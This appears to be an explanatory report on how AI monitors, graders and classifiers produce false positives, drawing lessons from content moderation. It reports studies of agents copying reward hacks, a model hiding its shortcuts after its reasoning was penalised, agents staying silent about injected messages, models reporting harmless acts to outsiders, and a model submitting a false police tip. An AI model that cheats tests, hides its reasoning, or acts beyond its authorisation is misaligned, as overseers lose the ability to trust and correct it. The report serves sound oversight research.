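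The probe's result is impressive, because a filter reading only the words could not have told the answers apart. The filter had the same problem with the parody of the town's founder. But at a false positive rate of 3 per cent, the probe would wrongly flag 30,000 of every million honest answers. A developer could reasonably use such a probe to decide which answers to investigate, but not to punish or shut down a model automatically.

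False alarms also depend on what the overseer asks. To monitor agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question after each action and measured the model's internal activity as it answered. In one set of long tasks, general questions produced false positives, perhaps because an honest agent doing a long job may take many steps the user never mentioned. The researchers therefore asked specifically about a hidden side task. A specific question like this helps only if the developer already knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

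Filters can interfere with oversight. The researchers left models such as Claude Opus 5.5 out of one comparison of monitors because those models blocked too many requests. A monitor has to read descriptions of sabotage to detect it, so the blocking may be another case of a filter mistaking mention for use.

### Graders that react to style

Developers use graders to compare models and to train them. A reward model, for example, learns from human preferences and then scores another model's answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate test questions and answers into African American English and checked whether 17 reward models still gave the better answer the higher score. Accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

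Some of these errors concerned safety. One reward model correctly scored a refusal higher for a request for "my partner's iPhone PIN", but it scored an answer that supplied a number higher when the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The evidence that reward models penalize African American English itself is mixed. All 17 models gave higher scores to standard English than to machine translations into African American English. On texts that people had written or translated, six gave significantly higher scores to standard English, nine gave higher scores to African American English, and two showed no significant difference. The machine translations may have scored badly partly because they sounded unnatural.

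AI graders also penalise expressed doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment that added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were right. In one test, a small Llama 3 model accepted 95 per cent of correct answers in their plain form but only 48 per cent when they expressed doubt. A larger Llama 3 model's acceptance rate fell from 95 to 92 per cent. Human judges did not show this bias.

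Those models are now old, but *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in newer ones. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in more and less confident language, then asked six models, including GPT-5.5, to review them. The reviewers consistently favoured the more confident versions. Whether the English resembled a native speaker's had much less effect.

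Some of that preference may be defensible. The less confident versions contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and they scored lowest of all the rewrites on a check of factual consistency. Saying that a method "seems to" work is a weaker claim than saying that it works. But a fair grader would mark a paper down for weak evidence, and the rewrites did not change the evidence.

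AI graders sometimes penalize unusual language and sometimes favour it. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) reports that six models rated learners' emails below versions rewritten by native speakers, much as Japanese readers did. But *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that graders gave identical content about half a point more, on a five-point scale, in Hindi or Hebrew than in several Western European languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most models favoured English when choosing between answers in two languages. A developer therefore can't correct the bias just by adding points for languages other than English.

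### Which lessons carry over from moderation?

Three causes of wrongful flags in content filters also apply to AI overseers. Harmful actions are rare, so even a good overseer can raise mostly false alarms. Overseers also rely on surface cues, as when Fable 5's filter treated a question about giraffes as dangerous biology. Missing context causes both false alarms and missed dangerous actions. Anthropic tried giving its action classifier only the agent's commands, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

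More context can help an AI overseer avoid mistakes. Sending code to a private repository may be routine, but sending it to a public one may leak a company's secrets. Anthropic now has the classifier check where the code is going before it decides.

However, an overseer cannot trust everything the watched system tells it. On a social media platform, the nurse who quoted a patient can explain the post on appeal. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, because an agent might invent a persuasive excuse. It also hides the results of commands, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at spotting unauthorised actions. But without them, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that tries to cancel a job by number looked the number up or made it up. So the lesson from moderation applies mainly to context from sources other than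 the agent, such as the user's request or the state of the files.

AI agents' actions are easier to audit than people's posts. A developer can log everything an agent does, replay those actions through a new overseer and count the wrongful flags before letting the overseer block anything. The developer can also run a disputed command in a disposable copy of the system to see what would have happened. Reviewers still have to decide what the user authorised, which the logs may not show. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

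A delay usually does less damage, too. A blocked agent can try another route within seconds, while the No Kings Coalition lost its Instagram account during its demonstrations. But the damage depends on who is waiting. When a classifier refuses a person's harmless medical question, the person loses an answer, much as a user loses a post. Claude Code also ends an unattended session after repeated blocks, so an agent can lose a night's work.

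### The case for strict overseers

Strict filters make most sense where one missed violation could do irreversible harm. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and that dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Sending a harmless question to a weaker model does much less harm than helping with an attack, so the company can justify many false positives. That argument doesn't apply to school biology once a filter can tell it apart from weapons research.

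A missed violation can also lead to more violations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could break the instructions by writing code just to pass the test. The study ran 17 experiments with versions of this choice, using 20,111 agents built on six commercial models and some open ones.

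In the first experiments, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. At that rate, one accepted cheat in a team of four would lead to nearly three more. If a single cheat and a wrongful block are equally harmful, an overseer should block work that is more than 50 per cent likely to be a cheat. Counting the harm from the three copies lowers that threshold to about 20 per cent.

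Rejecting cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading among AI agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway. A stricter reviewer could have rejected only one more cheat. Hiding rejected cheats from other agents might help more, because the record gives them a working method. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30 per cent after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only 12 per cent when they warned others about the faulty test.

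The results may not apply to every system. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

The study also suggests that strict but inaccurate checks can encourage cheating. Vaid deliberately chose problems with a faulty test that rejected every correct solution, a false positive. When the record showed only six honest teammates failing the test, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying of an accepted cheat from 86 to 44 per cent in GPT-4.1, and from 95 to 81 per cent in a newer OpenAI model.

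## What do wrongful flags do to the AI systems being policed?

In Vaid's experiments, agents were more likely to cheat after seeing honest work fail a faulty test. People also change what they write when they expect a filter to penalize it.

### How people write around a filter

On TikTok and other platforms, users write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide" and "seggs" instead of "sex". These substitutes, known as algospeak, help both a person who encourages self-harm and a volunteer who tries to prevent it. If a platform adds "unalive" to its word list, the volunteer needs another word. Someone who searches for help under "suicide" may never find the volunteer's video.

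Other users avoid a subject or stop posting, which can lower a filter's measured error rate. Suppose people write 10,000 acceptable posts, 1,000 of them about a war. The filter wrongly flags 10 per cent of the war posts and 1 per cent of the rest, or 190 in all, so its false positive rate is 1.9 per cent. If people write half as many posts about the war, the rate falls to about 1.5 per cent, although the filter still wrongly flags the same share of each kind of post.

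Filtering didn't change behaviour in the two randomised trials on Nextdoor, but those trials tested filtering of offensive content. Someone who has lost an account over an acceptable post has a much stronger reason to write differently next time.

### When a flag becomes a penalty

An AI model can adapt in a similar way if its developer uses flags in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the grader also reads this text, training changes what the model writes there too.

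Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It can solve the problem honestly, which works 40 per cent of the time, or take a shortcut by copying the expected answers into the program, which always works. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. Passing earns 10 points, and the developer deducts 8 points whenever a monitor flags the model's reasoning for mentioning a shortcut.

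| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and says so | 10 | 2 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 10 | 10 |
| Solves the problem honestly, without mentioning shortcuts | 4 | 4 |
| Considers the shortcut, rejects it and solves the problem honestly | 4 | −4 |

The penalty makes honest work score higher than an openly admitted shortcut, but a silent shortcut still scores highest. The last row shows a wrongful flag, in which the monitor misclassifies a mention of cheating as an intention to cheat. Training would then discourage the model from explaining why it rejected the shortcut.

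### Google's accidental experiment

Google has described a real case of the first problem. In a small training run, the people who set up the training accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. No production model came out of the run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's account, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

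During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have taken about 11 of the first 100 without mentioning them, and about 46 of the later 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10 per cent, while suspicious words fell by 61 per cent. Perhaps the model also described its shortcuts in less obvious language. A developer who tracked only those words would have thought cheating was falling sharply when it had probably increased.

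In a comparable run, after Google hid the model's reasoning from the process that scored it, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on.

Google's result shows what can happen when training punishes a model for disclosing real shortcuts. Google did not measure the effect of false positives, but how training works suggests that flagging honest reasoning would also discourage disclosure, as in the last row of the table.

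Models can also learn misleading reasoning even when nobody penalises the reasoning directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used openly available models to reproduce earlier research on reward hacking. When the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original version, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt. This may have happened because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

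### Do AI agents report what they find?

Silence is a particular problem when an agent has seen something its user should know about. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). Each agent looked up a fact for its user, such as whether a booking was still active, on a page that also contained a message to a different AI agent. In the harmful version, the message might tell that other agent to cancel the booking and hide the change. Some messages were in plain English and others in ROT13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

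In half of these sessions, the user added one sentence asking to be told about any messages addressed to other AI agents. The table shows how often the agents reported such a message to the user, out of 128 sessions in each case.

| Message | User did not ask | User asked |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and harmless | 2 | 116 |
| Readable and harmful | 16 | 127 |
| Encoded and harmless | 2 | 70 |
| Encoded and harmful | 0 | 70 |

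Claude made all 16 unprompted reports about readable harmful messages. Under a looser definition that counted any acknowledgement of an incoming message, Claude made 29 of the 36 reports.

The agents rarely followed the harmful messages, and only 6 of the 512 sessions with such a message ended in a harmful outcome. An overseer that checked only the agents' actions would therefore have found little wrong, and the user usually wouldn't have learned that somebody had tried to manipulate an agent. Guey and colleagues found 11 cases with readable messages in which the agent had clearly understood the message and still didn't tell the user. Silence alone doesn't prove that an agent was hiding anything, since it may not have understood the message.

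A filter also kept Claude from reporting. It blocked 45 of Claude's 64 sessions with harmful encoded messages and 42 of the 64 with harmless ones, but none with readable messages. It was apparently reacting to something about the code rather than the harm. The blocked harmless sessions look like false positives, though the filter's actual rule is unknown. Blocking the harmful sessions may have been reasonable, but it kept Claude from warning its user in them.

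### Reporting to outsiders

Telling the user about a suspicious message is a modest step compared with contacting the authorities. Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, uses one AI agent to test another through conversations with simulated users and tools, then scores the tested agent's behaviour. In one set of tests, models acted as agents inside fictional organisations and came across apparent misconduct. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri*, whether they reported it depended heavily on how much autonomy they had and how involved the organisation's leaders were.

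Some models tried to report acts that the test explicitly described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers suspected that the models were following cues in the story instead of weighing the harm. A story with a factory, a pipe and a secretive manager may resemble a pollution scandal even when the pipe carries only clean water. The reporting model is acting as an overseer here, and it makes the same mistake as a filter that reacts to a word without considering its context.

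The models in those tests are now old, so the results are weak evidence about how often current agents would do this. But serious wrongdoing is rare, so even a low error rate could make most of their reports false, as with an overseer's alarms.

The announcement of the Petri tool lists whistleblowing among the misaligned behaviours found in tests of 14 models. That label is understandable if nobody authorised the models to contact outsiders. But an overseer that scored all whistleblowing as misbehaviour would give the same score to an agent that reported poisoned water and one that raised an alarm about clean water.

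### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic 81 days after Claude submitted it. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and said nobody had forwarded it to them.

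The model was wrong to submit the form, but people had given it a task that let it act on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists wrongly submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world effects found so far as minimal.

This case shows why a developer can't simply exempt reports to the authorities from checks. A made-up tip can waste investigators' time or raise a family's hopes, and it may be worded just like a true one. The model wasn't reporting anything it had seen, so this wasn't a failed attempt at whistleblowing and provides no evidence about how well AI agents judge wrongdoing.

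The spam label was correct here, whether software or a person applied it. But if police sites start treating everything from AI agents as spam, they will label true tips as spam too.

### Telling an objection from misbehaviour

An agent can also object without contacting anyone, by refusing part of a task. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. When Claude declines to help, it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector", according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may refuse without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, and it should not quietly do worse work while implying that it is doing its best.

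An overseer can check whether an agent's words match its actions more easily than whether its refusal was justified. An agent that says "I won't approve this invoice" and leaves it unapproved passes this check, while one that says it checked the invoice carefully but deliberately skipped a step fails. An open refusal can still be wrong, for instance if the invoice was valid, but a person can then overrule it.

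The opposing view is that letting models object makes their misbehavior harder to detect. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter argues that if developers give a model complicated goals, they can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. Another worries that a model caught doing something suspicious could easily invent an elaborate justification. A model built to always obey would be easier to monitor in this respect, because any refusal would show that something had gone wrong, but it would also obey a user who told it to falsify safety records.

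None of these experiments tested whether an overseer could distinguish a justified objection from misbehaviour. The nearest work, *Why do models task game*, examined why several models exploit loopholes in their tasks. It found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and its grader's capability. The same method could be used on refusals. If an agent objects to a forged invoice only when it believes someone is watching, its objection is less convincing than if it objects either way. This test could provide a useful warning sign, but it couldn't prove that an objection is justified, since an agent could be sincere and mistaken every time.

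### Keeping monitoring separate from training

The simplest safeguard is to let a monitor read a model's reasoning without using what it finds to score the model. This proposal has the best evidence of any here, because the model in Google's comparison kept mentioning its hacks when its reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. Without this safeguard, a developer could lose an effective way to catch reward hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to read another's reasoning during programming tasks. They found that this could catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and answers.

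Developers can still act on what the monitor finds under separation. If the reasoning reveals a faulty test, the developer can repair it. The developer can also penalise a shortcut visible in the finished program without penalising the model for admitting it. Some pressure may remain if the developer repeatedly discards training runs that the monitor flags, since the surviving models may be those that say less. The experiment with openly available models shows that separation doesn't guarantee honest reasoning.

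False positives do much less damage when a flag only prompts a second check. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), software searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. Claude found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Nearly all the first-stage flags therefore led to nothing comparable, which was acceptable because they only triggered a review. Using the same flags as penalties would have taught a model to avoid even innocent web addresses.

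### Letting the system explain itself

Guey and colleagues found that one added sentence raised agents' reports of readable harmful messages from 16 to 127 out of 128, which is some evidence for inviting explanations. But they tested whether agents mention a message, not whether an agent's explanation helps an overseer reach the right verdict. Other evidence suggests that it does not, since Anthropic's action classifier did worse when it could read the agent's explanations and the results of the agent's commands.

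An overseer could instead treat an agent's explanation as a claim to check. If an agent says a test is faulty, the developer can run a known correct solution against it. If an agent says the user approved a deletion, the overseer can look for the approval in the user's messages. Some claims are harder to check, such as an agent's statement that it meant no harm. This compromise seems sensible, but it has not been tested.

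### Sending disagreements to people

A person could settle the matter when an agent disputes a flag or when two overseers disagree. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related system already in use. When a classifier detects that a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person can later find out that the flag was wrong, but the task has already ended. Ending a task by mistake does little harm in a test environment, but it would do more if the agent were halfway through moving a hospital's records.

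Anthropic's account doesn't show how often people correct the classifier. Human review doesn't guarantee a good decision either, since Anthropic's hired testers let most dangerous commands through and grew less careful over time. This is a reason to send people only real disagreements, but none of these studies measured how well people would settle them. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that Anthropic's constitution has several ambitious aims but no procedure for resolving conflicts between them. A reviewer who must decide whether an agent was right to disobey needs some rule about which aim comes first.

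Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose such a procedure for agents that report the company that made or deployed them. They would protect a report only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The agent had privileged access to the information.
- It alleges significant wrongdoing by the company.
- The claim is coherent and reliable evidence doesn't contradict it.
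- The agent uses an authorised channel, normally starting with the company's own compliance staff. In urgent cases it may go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator.

Investigators without special access would see a pseudonym instead of the agent's identity. Other disclosures of secret information would count as unauthorised under the procedure.

The Philadelphia tip would easily fail this test, since the model had no inside information and wasn't reporting its maker. The condition about evidence is more troublesome. If a company has falsified its safety logs, an agent's true report will contradict records that look reliable, just as a nurse's early warning about a drug contradicts the regulator. Slavkovik and colleagues argue for the design but have not tested it, and they acknowledge that companies have little incentive to build such channels and that attackers could exploit them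 to extract secrets.

### Testing overseers on unusual but legitimate behaviour

Developers could also test an overseer on cases where an agent does something unusual for a good reason, such as stopping work because the instructions are contradictory or telling the user that a colleague's figures look false. Evidence that this helps comes from content filters, not AI overseers. HateCheck, which includes posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, exposed errors that an overall accuracy score would have hidden.

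A good test would pair each legitimate case with a similar illegitimate one. In one version, an agent refuses to approve an invoice because the supplier doesn't exist. In the other, it refuses because a hidden message told it to, but claims that the supplier doesn't exist. An overseer that flags both is reacting to the refusal, and one that passes both is accepting the agent's stated reason without checking it. The test could also vary how serious the wrongdoing is, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does when it asks models whether a witness should report an offender. That would show whether an overseer approves of a report to a regulator about poisoned water but not one about missing office supplies.

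The number of test cases also matters. If an overseer makes no wrongful flags in 30 legitimate cases, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 legitimate cases with no wrongful flags. The developer would also have to keep some cases private. Otherwise, a later overseer might learn the answers in training and still fail when an agent objects in a way the cases don't cover.
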